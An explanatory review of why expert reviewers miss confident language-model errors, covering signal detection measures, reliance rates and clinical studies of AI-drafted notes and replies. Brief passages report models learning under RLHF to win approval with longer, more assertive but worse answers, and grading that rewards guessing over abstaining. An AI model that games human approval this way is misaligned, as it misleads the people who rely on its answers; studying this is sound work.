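# Hallucination detection by expert users: why specialists miss confident model errors and what training can change

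## What it takes to detect a model's error

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products, produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Some of this output is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. The usual safeguard is to have someone who knows the subject read the output before anyone acts on it. Research on hallucination detection by expert users examines how often physicians, lawyers, researchers and programmers spot the false statements, and what hinders them. The research comes from medicine, psychology and software engineering, which use different vocabularies, so this section defines its terms first.

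### Hallucination, fabrication and confident error

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source. Suppose a model turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and the note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned. That is a hallucination even if the patient has the allergy, because nothing in the recording supports it.

A fabrication is a hallucination that names something that doesn't exist. The familiar cases come from law. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) cites lawyers who faced discipline in court in 2025 because their filings contained case law that a model had made up.

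A confident error is a wrong output whose wording gives the reader no sign of doubt. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a non-expert answered technical questions from memory. One question was about GROUP BY, a clause in the database language SQL that collects rows sharing a value, and the answer described splitting a query across several machines. A person wrote that answer, but a model's confident errors can take the same form, with the right vocabulary and structure but the wrong content. The categories overlap, since an invented court case is usually a confident error too.

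Definitions of hallucination vary. Norman and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination if it comes without qualifying language and a competent human expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. This definition works for grading models but is awkward for grading experts. If the expert's verdict decides what counts as a hallucination, the expert can never miss one, so a study of misses needs an answer key that does not depend on the reviewer.

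*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident errors to how developers train and grade models. Training on a large body of text works well for regular patterns such as spelling and badly for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. By the paper's analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Later training could teach it to output "I don't know" in those cases, but most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, they got three different dates, all wrong. According to *On the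 Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose preferences guide later training also often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, which makes the trained model more likely to produce confident answers.

Whether better training could eliminate hallucinations depends partly on how they are defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on all inputs, whereas Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no such errors. The two results are compatible because the proof treats any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would seem to include an abstention. Under either definition, a model can give the reader a guessed date and a well-attested date in identical wording.

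### Four steps, four ways to fail

To catch an error, a reader has to notice something worth doubting, recall or look up the relevant fact, compare it with the text, and act on the mismatch. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work. For example, a model might draft a discharge letter that says "methotrexate 10 mg daily". Methotrexate, a common drug for rheumatoid arthritis, is taken once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal.

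A physician can read past "daily" in a letter that should say methotrexate 10 mg weekly, because the drug, dose and disease fit together. This can happen even if the physician would answer correctly at once when asked how often patients take the drug. A surgeon who rarely prescribes methotrexate notices that the line looks odd but can't recall the right interval and has no reference at hand. Another reader has the correct entry open, checks the drug name and dose against it, and overlooks the one word that differs. A junior doctor sees that the letter says daily and the reference says weekly, but assumes the specialist had a reason and signs.

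These four cases look identical from the outside because the error got through in each. A miss rate alone can't show which step failed, and the remedies differ. For example, more training in pharmacology would help the surgeon but not the junior doctor.

The hardest step in detection also depends on the kind of error. A search easily exposes an invented court case because it finds nothing, so the danger is that nobody searches. If the case is real but the model misreports its holding, a search will find the case, and someone has to read the judgment to catch the error. Marín predicts a similar difference for software that screens answers by converting them to points in a numerical space. Invented mechanisms and institutions should be easier to detect because they tend to bring in vocabulary foreign to the topic, which shifts the answer's position. "Sydney" and "Canberra", as answers to a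 question about Australia's capital, should sit close together although only one is correct. This is a working hypothesis about one family of automated detectors, and it applies to human readers only by analogy.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists score tasks like this with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception, such as listening for a tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and industrial inspection among its later uses, and checking a model's output is a similar task. Flagging a false statement is a hit, accepting one is a miss, and flagging a correct statement is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every statement produces some doubt in the reviewer, that false statements produce more on average, and that the reviewer flags any statement whose doubt exceeds a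 personal threshold, called the criterion.

Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of false statements that the reviewer flags. F is the false alarm rate, the share of correct statements that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average doubt produced by false statements and by correct ones. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell false statements from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold for flagging relative to the midpoint between those two averages. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to flag statements and negative when the reviewer flags them readily.

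Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 checks a document of 200 statements, 10 of them false. The reviewer catches 6 errors and misses 4. The reviewer also flags 19 of the 190 correct statements, so 6 of the 25 flags, or 24%, are right. Since z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.1) is about −1.28, d′ is about 1.5, which means the reviewer has a real ability to tell errors from correct statements. The value of c is about 0.5, which means the reviewer leans towards letting statements pass.

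If the same reviewer checks the output of a better model, with only 2 false statements in 200, the expected number of hits falls to 1.2 while false alarms stay at about 20, so only about 6% of flags lead to a real error. This calculation assumes that the reviewer is just as good at detecting errors as before, and it leaves out any effect that their rarity has on attention.

Accuracy is a poor measure of error detection in these conditions. In the original document, the reviewer classifies 177 of the 200 statements correctly, or 88.5%, while a person who flags nothing scores 95%.

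An employer unhappy about the 4 misses might tell the reviewer to be more suspicious. The table shows how this would change the results for the original document, assuming the theory holds exactly. It also includes a reviewer who is better at telling errors from correct statements.

| Reviewer | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 190) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
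| Original | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 19 | 24% |
| More suspicious | 1.5 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 16% |
| Very suspicious | 1.5 | −0.5 | 9 | 75 | 11% |
| Better at telling errors apart | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Suspicion makes readers flag statements on less doubt, but it doesn't make false statements seem more doubtful than correct ones. The hit rate and the false alarm rate therefore rise together, and d′, the difference between their z-values, stays the same. To raise d′, readers need something that helps them tell false statements from correct ones, such as knowledge or a source to check against. Suspicion may still be the right policy, even if it produces 75 false alarms, when a miss can kill a patient and a false alarm takes a minute.

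Confusing the two quantities has misled people before. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the president of the Radiological Society of North America used a 1949 address to raise the question of why different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Part of the reason was that they had different criteria. The profession responded by having radiologists read all images with a low threshold and then re-read the positive ones with a high one.

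A more recent example is Bad News, an online game meant to teach players to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a re-analysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players readier to reject headlines but no better at telling true from false. In one of the experiments, by Basol and colleagues, the effect on readiness to reject headlines was 0.47 standard deviations, while the effect on the ability to tell true from false was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The players judged news headlines, so the result illustrates the distinction but does not measure how people read model output.

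The formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve with equal spread for both kinds of statement. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal spread as the shakier assumption. If the spreads differ, d′ shifts with the criterion, and checking for this requires graded ratings of doubt rather than simple flag-or-pass data. Small samples are also a problem, because a single answer can change d′ noticeably. If the reviewer above had caught 7 errors instead of 6, d′ would have been 1.8. Hit rates close to 100% make both measures hard to interpret. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on whether models could tell word pairs they had generated from word pairs the experimenters had supplied. Hit rates were at the ceiling, so a high d′ meant only that a model seldom raised false alarms. A review study would have the same problem if its planted errors were too easy to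 catch.

### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Another line of research treats the AI system as an adviser. A person answers a question, sees the system's answer, and answers again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two rates for this sequence. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to correct advice when their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

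RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR = correct answers kept ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

The ideal is 1 on both rates. A person who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never changes their answer has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1, so neither rate means much without the other. Both rates exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or on themselves. An older method counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, but these two rates don't count it when the person would have got the answer wrong unaided.

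Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures by having about 200 online participants judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When participants received only the system's advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system's prediction raised RAIR to 39%, a borderline significant difference, while RSR stayed about the same, at 69%.

RSR bears on the later steps of detection, comparing and acting, if a correct first answer means the person already had the relevant fact. Participants given only the system's advice abandoned 28% of their correct answers when the system contradicted them. But their first answers were right only about 55% of the time on a two-way choice, which is close to chance. Some of the abandoned answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, so the 28% may not show how often specialists give up something they know.

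Few studies in this literature test specialists. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty used lay participants, and 20 used the two-stage procedure, in which people commit to an answer before they see the advice. A physician who signs a drafted letter, or a programmer who reviews a model's code, normally has not recorded a first answer, and RAIR and RSR cannot be computed without one. Hits, misses and false alarms are better measures for the review of drafts.

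### How the design of a study limits its findings

Researchers who seed errors know what there is to find, so they can compute a hit rate, but seeded errors may not resemble the ones that models make unprompted. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, object for this reason to test sets made by instructing a model to write something plausible and false. Marín adds that such text carries traces of the instruction, which a detector can pick up instead of the falsehood.

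Seeding errors also fixes their base rate, usually far above what reviewers see at work. In the hotel-review experiment, the advisory system was 86% accurate, but the experimenters selected cases so that half of its advice was wrong. Hit rates from such a study may still be informative, but the share of flags that turn out to be right will not carry over to a setting where errors are rare.

Natural errors avoid both objections but raise a new one, because people have to establish which statements are wrong, and they are most likely to miss the errors that are hardest to detect. Ren and colleagues had three trained annotators label the same 200 real conversations. Their agreement on whether a reply contained a hallucination was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is conventionally considered moderate. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess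 clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had two doctors check every sentence of model-written clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Even with this careful procedure, an error that both doctors overlooked is counted as correct.

Studies also differ in whether they prime reviewers by telling them that errors may be present or which kinds to look for. A general warning should mostly lower the criterion. A list of specific error types might also raise d′, because it shows reviewers which comparisons to make. Either way, reviewers have less to notice on their own. A primed study therefore measures what people can find when they are asked to look for errors, while an unprimed study comes closer to measuring what they find when reading for some other purpose. Studies that seed errors and prime reviewers are convenient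 to run, but their hit rates are probably best read as an upper estimate for ordinary work.

### How often models are wrong

The probability that a flagged error is real depends partly on the base rate of hallucinations, and published rates differ widely. In the conversations that Ren and colleagues annotated, 251 of 800 replies (31.4%) contained a hallucination, and the rate was 60% for mathematics and number problems. Those conversations date from April to August 2023, so the figures are historical. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%). They classed 84 of the 191 as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

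Much of the gap between 31.4% and 1.47% comes from what the researchers counted. The first figure is the share of replies to open questions that contained at least one false claim, while the second is the share of hallucinated sentences in summaries written with the source at hand. The clinical figure looks worse per document. The 191 hallucinated sentences across 450 notes amount to roughly two for every five notes, and major hallucinations to about one for every five.

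The rate also depends on how people set the model up. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 configurations on 25 consultations each. One produced 4 major hallucinations. Revising its prompt reduced that to 1, while a version that first extracted individual facts from the transcript produced 25. So even a current figure for a named model would not establish the rate in a particular clinic or firm, and neither of these two studies gives a figure for the models of 2026. Users can find their own base rate only by checking a random sample of their own output against sources.

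The error rate is worth estimating because it affects how likely a flag is to be right. Suppose the reviewer from the worked example, with the same hit rate of 0.6 and false alarm rate of 0.1, checked a set of items. If 31.4% of the items were wrong, about 73% of the reviewer's flags would be right. If 1.47% of the items were wrong, about 8% of the flags would be right.

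## How often professionals miss errors in drafts they review

Published figures for how often professionals let a computer's error through range from about 7% to about 67%. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. The 67% comes from primary care physicians who edited drafted replies to patients, and the 7% from pathologists who judged tissue images first on their own and later with a computer's estimate visible. Much of the gap is due to the two figures measuring different things.

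### Drafted replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a task that many doctors now do, which is to edit and send a model's draft reply to a message from a patient through the clinic's website. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

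The researchers recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, as PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports. Each physician worked through 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors:

- a misspelled medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
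- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Only 5 flagged the problem with the reply about the child. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and one physician corrected all four. These rates are rough because the sample was so small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true rate among similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%, so it's unclear from these results which of the four errors was hardest to catch.

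Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (7 to 9 people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 per draft must have edited the text and still left the error in. Editing a draft is therefore poor evidence that the reader has found the error.

The four errors also test different steps of detection. Readers easily pass over a misspelling even when they know the drug, and outdated vaccine guidance looks correct to anyone who missed the update. The reply about the stomach bug could be sound advice for a child who has one, so to catch that error a physician had to return to the original message and work out what the reply had left out. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, says that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. Omissions aren't hallucinations,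 so the two-thirds figure covers more than false statements.

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, 75% considered them safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. Only one physician had corrected every error, so at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had "sent" a patient a reply with an error in it.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have declined because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but testing it would require giving some physicians a higher share of faulty drafts than others. The results also don't show whether physicians missed errors because they couldn't tell good drafts from bad ones (low sensitivity) or because they needed strong doubts before they intervened (a strict criterion). Calculating sensitivity, or d′, requires a false alarm rate. Edits to correct drafts can't provide one, since physicians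 often reword a correct reply because they prefer their own phrasing.

The simulation may overstate or understate the problem in clinics. Errors chosen for a study may be easier to notice than those that occur naturally because they are clear-cut and serious, or harder to notice because a casual reader would accept them. Physicians in practice can also ignore a draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live pilots, clinicians made little use of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending.

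### Whether editing improves a draft

A physician can improve a document and still miss errors in it. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*. They assigned 21 physicians in the eye department to two groups, and 17 completed the work. Eight edited drafts that a language model had produced by extracting facts from the patient's record into a template. The other nine wrote the same documents themselves, using a template with the same structure. Each participant prepared a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts for comparison.

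Specialists who didn't know which group a document came from rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Document | Unedited drafts | Edited drafts | Written by physicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Editing raised the average score by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referral letters, and the confidence intervals for edited and unedited documents don't overlap. The advantage of edited drafts over documents that physicians wrote alone is less certain, because in the main analysis it was statistically significant only for referral letters.

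By the trial's estimates, the physicians spent more than six minutes editing each summary, about a minute less than the physicians who wrote their own, and the difference was not statistically significant. A doctor with a full inbox may give a drafted reply much less attention.

The trial didn't measure a miss rate, because Takayama and colleagues seeded no errors and didn't count how many remained after editing. A physician who improved the wording and restored two missing findings could raise a document's score while overlooking a wrong dose. Only one rater scored each case, so nobody knows whether a second specialist would have agreed. The raters could often guess which documents physicians had written alone (76% of the time for summaries), so the blinding was incomplete. Kyoto University's ophthalmology department had co-developed the tool.

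Counts of errors before and after review would be more informative than quality ratings. *For the record* cites one such comparison, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This result strongly favours human review, but speech recognition software can produce words that make no sense in context, which a reader may notice more readily than a language model's fluent mistakes.

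### How much physicians change in real notes

Physicians in many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Researchers can compare the draft with the signed note to see what the physician changed. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. Among the 960 notes with edit data, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%.

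A note may have gone unedited because the draft had no errors. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for quality and reported no problems in 68% of them, hallucinations in 11.5%, and omissions in 18%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

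These percentages include only the errors the physicians noticed, typically about four hours after the visit and without a transcript to check against. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors compare every sentence with a transcript and found about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. The Davis physicians reported a hallucination in about one note in nine. Any hallucination they overlooked would have lowered their figure, but the difference between the two results isn't a miss rate, because the projects used different systems and definitions.

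Physicians who edit AI-drafted notes often change the clinical content. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. The edits concerned tests, procedures and orders in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medications in 27.3%, while changes to tone or expressed certainty were rare. In one example, a physician replaced "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg. Many other edits added detail, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night". According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, physicians edit the assessment and plan section most heavily. The Irvine sample contained only notes that someone had edited, and it can't be used to estimate how many errors physicians miss.

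In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used a scribe for 248 notes. They added 18,140 words to the drafts and deleted only 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. Doctors can fix an omission by adding words, but correcting a false statement usually means deleting or replacing them. So in at least half of these notes, either the draft contained nothing false or the doctor left the error in, and the edit counts don't show which.

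To find out how often clinicians miss errors in AI-drafted notes, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the visits. *From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that studies of scribes in actual use focus on documentation time and workload and don't measure whether clinicians catch the scribes' errors.

### The 7% estimate from pathology

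A much lower figure comes from an experiment in which researchers recorded experts' judgements before showing them the computer's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The estimate matters because genetic tests can give false results when a sample contains too few tumour cells. After a two-week break, the participants judged the same images again with predictions from an image-analysis model.

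Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. They recorded automation bias only when a participant's unaided estimate was correct but the model's prediction and the aided estimate were both wrong. This happened in 38 of 560 aided judgments, or about 7%. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, which they cite, found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

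This narrow measure usefully excludes images that the expert had already got wrong unaided. But the 560 judgments include all the cases in which the model was right, and automation bias in this sense couldn't occur in those. A clinic would also want to know how often experts give way when they are right and the model is wrong, but the published totals aren't enough to calculate that. If a correct expert faced a wrong prediction in half of the 560 cases, 38 reversals would mean that experts gave way 14% of the time. If it happened in a fifth of the cases, the rate would be 34%.

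Some of the 38 reversals may have been unrelated to the model. People who estimate the same percentage two weeks apart can give different answers, and a small change can move an estimate across the 25% line. No group repeated the task unaided, so there is no way to tell how many reversals happened by chance.

The threshold also hides partial influence. On average, participants' aided estimates were about halfway between their original estimate and the model's prediction. A pathologist who first estimated 60% and then saw a prediction of 30% might settle on 45%. If the true figure were 60%, the model would have introduced a 15-point error, but the estimate would still count as correct because it remained above 25%. Participants also moved towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates, though by less. More experienced participants moved less overall, which limits the harm from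 bad advice but also the benefit of good advice.

Participants made half of the judgments in each round under a 10-second countdown. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 cases each. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the difference is suggestive at best.

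### Why the rates differ

The choice of denominator accounts for a large part of the gap. Biro's 20 physicians reviewed 18 drafts each, or 360 in all, of which 80 were faulty. They missed about 53 of the faulty drafts, which is 67% of the faulty drafts but 15% of all the drafts they reviewed. The 15% is the figure comparable to the pathologists' 7%. Counting by physician gives a higher figure than either, since 95% of the physicians sent at least one message with an error.

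The figures also differ in whether they include errors that the professional didn't know enough to catch. In Biro's study, a physician who had never learned the current vaccine guidance counts as having missed the error, but an image that a pathologist got wrong unaided can't count toward the 7%, even if the later answer followed the model. Biro's definition of a miss is also broad because it depends on what the physician sent. A physician who noticed the misspelled drug name but left it alone, having decided that the patient would understand it, would count as having missed it.

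The tasks also differ. The pathologists produced a single number for each image and the model predicted the same quantity, so they knew exactly what to compare. A drafted message makes several claims and may leave out the one that matters, and nothing in it marks the sentence that needs checking. Equally careful people would probably miss more errors in messages, though neither experiment tested both tasks.

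Time and stakes probably matter too, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much. Participants may have been less careful than they are at work because no real patient depended on their answers, or more careful if they knew that researchers would examine them. The pathologists' countdown was also a poor imitation of ordinary time pressure, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

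### The missing comparison with human error

A miss rate alone doesn't show that the model made matters worse. Biro's study had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so we don't know how many would have overlooked the blood clot or the child's ketoacidosis unaided. It also had no drafts by human colleagues, and physicians might miss just as many errors in a reply written by a nurse or junior doctor.

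Unaided work was far from perfect in the studies that measured it. In the Kyoto trial, documents that physicians wrote alone scored lower than the edited drafts, and raters judged the unedited drafts about as safe as the physicians' own documents. In the pathology experiment, participants without a countdown were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone and 11.7 when they had the model's prediction, although the model also led them into some new errors.

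A meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera comes closer to isolating the effect of bad advice. It found that wrong advice from clinical decision-support systems made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, physicians who would get 20% of cases wrong unaided would get about 25% wrong after seeing wrong advice. Those systems advised clinicians on matters such as prescriptions and heart tracings, so the figure may not apply to fluent drafts. To get an equivalent figure for drafts, researchers would need to give some physicians the faulty draft and others only the patient's message, then compare their replies.

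## Why a wrong answer looks right to someone who knows the subject

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the case of a 24-year-old woman with poorly controlled asthma who arrives at an emergency department after an hour of palpitations. Her pulse is regular, at 194 beats a minute. The model recommended an injection of adenosine, explaining correctly that this is the standard first treatment for that heart rhythm. But adenosine can severely constrict the airways of a person with asthma, and the correct answer was another drug, verapamil.

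Many physicians know both facts about adenosine. Reading the answer brings to mind the one that supports it, but they have to recall the other on their own. The reply about a stomach bug in the study by Biro and colleagues posed the same difficulty.

### Knowing a fact without using it

Most people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson reported in 1981. According to an article on Brewminate, 80% of their participants missed the error but later answered correctly when asked who took the animals on the Ark. The researchers had warned participants that some questions would have something wrong with them and had shown them an example. So even reviewers who have been told to look for errors can miss one that contradicts something they all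 know.

According to *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), people miss the wrong name because it is closely related in meaning to the right one. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes a version of the illusion in which people are asked for the famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. They usually accept the question, even though they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. They seem to check only that the name roughly fits.

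Language models generate words that suit the context, so many of their errors probably suit it too. In the methotrexate letter, for example, "daily" is a common dosing interval and appears where a dosing interval belongs.

Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested whether experts always notice errors in questions about their own field. They gave biology and history graduate students questions from both subjects and asked them to watch for errors while answering. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were searching for gold. Students missed fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the researchers printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them.

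Readers are unlikely to skip a word in bold, so the students had probably read the errors without comparing them with what they knew. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people often judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving the relevant fact, because the shortcuts usually give the right answer.

Expertise therefore gave partial protection. The experiment may overstate the problem for professional reviewers, because the students also had to answer the question, which drew their attention away from its false assumption. A physician polishing a letter has to divide their attention in a similar way, but someone asked only to verify a dose does not. Practising specialists might also do better than graduate students, who are at an early stage of expertise.

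Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people also catch these errors more often when errors are common. If the same is true of model output, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Errors that people missed also harmed their later memory, so a reviewer who approves a false statement may become less sure of the truth.

Ease of reading also helps a wrong answer look right. Song and Schwarz found in 2008 that people fell for the Moses illusion less often when the question was harder to read. Text from a language model is nearly always easy to read.

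### Signs of competence in model output

Readers can reasonably use shortcuts to judge whether a person's writing is reliable. Someone who uses the terminology correctly has usually trained in the field, and someone who cites a paper has probably read at least some of it. A long, detailed answer takes knowledge to write, and people tend to hedge when they are unsure. A language model can easily produce correct terminology, citations, detail and a confident tone whether or not the content is right.

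Suppose junior doctors use terminology correctly in 90% of their sound answers and only 30% of their unsound ones. Correct terminology then triples the odds that an answer is sound. If a model uses terminology correctly in 99% of its sound answers and 98% of its unsound ones, correct terminology barely changes the odds. Readers who judge a model's answer as they would a colleague's will give terminology far too much weight.

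In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on fluency, structure and plausible-looking citations, and they accepted some well-written wrong answers as credible. They also blurred criteria they were supposed to score separately, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The study was exploratory, and the researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so denser tasks may not be the only reason for the trend.

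Length and confident wording can also win approval for flawed answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites Hosking and colleagues on assertive answers and Kabir and colleagues on verbose ones. It also describes an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model to produce the kind of answers that users of the question-and-answer site StackExchange had voted for. The model's answers became longer and worse.

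A long answer also gives the reader more to check. Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian account of a Bloomberg column, describes a study in *Science* that tested 19 language models in political conversations with nearly 80,000 people. When the researchers instructed models to persuade with facts and information, the models made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The participants weren't specialists judging work in their own field. Specialists might have been harder to persuade, but they would have had only about 24 seconds to check each claim.

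A step-by-step explanation can be useful evidence because it shows where an answer came from. In the adenosine case, Yan and colleagues also tried a model that could search medical guidelines while it worked. It first proposed adenosine, then looked up the drug's safety in asthma, found the warning and switched to verapamil. A physician who read those steps would have seen the warning that the shorter answer left out.

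Three physicians compared GPT-o3's reasoning with and without such tools across 315 cases, and they preferred the version with tools in 84% of them. They also ranked its final recommendation first more often than those of the other two models. The physicians sometimes ranked a wrong recommendation first, which Yan and colleagues count as overreliance. This measure is too harsh, because the physicians had to rank the three recommendations in strict order and so had to put a wrong one first when all three were wrong.

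### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

A citation can raise a reader's trust even if the reader never checks it, although it should be more useful than fluent wording because it can be checked. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which even random citations increased non-experts' trust in a model's answers.

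In one study, 46 physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 responses. They came from 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. They used CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model (here Llama-4 Scout) to answer from the passages it finds.

For each question, the physician first chose an answer unaided. The screen then showed CORA's answer and the passages it cited. The physician marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer, then kept or changed the original choice. The invitation to the study did not mention that some of CORA's answers and citations were wrong.

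The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's responses. Of the 46, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Chanda and colleagues also calculated how often physicians accepted correct advice (RAIR) and resisted wrong advice (RSR). Both rates were about 64% overall, but each differed sharply depending on whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

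| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one 77% of the time and gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong 65% of the time. The similar rates suggest that they barely distinguished good advice from bad. When they saw no such support, the rates were 34% and 8%.

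On average, it still made sense to trust the citations. Three physicians rated the citations for 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one citation seemed to support the answer and on 65.8% of the others. The danger was the few wrong answers that came with a convincing passage, which might discuss the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. As with Moses and the Ark, readers can mistake a close match in topic for a correct statement.

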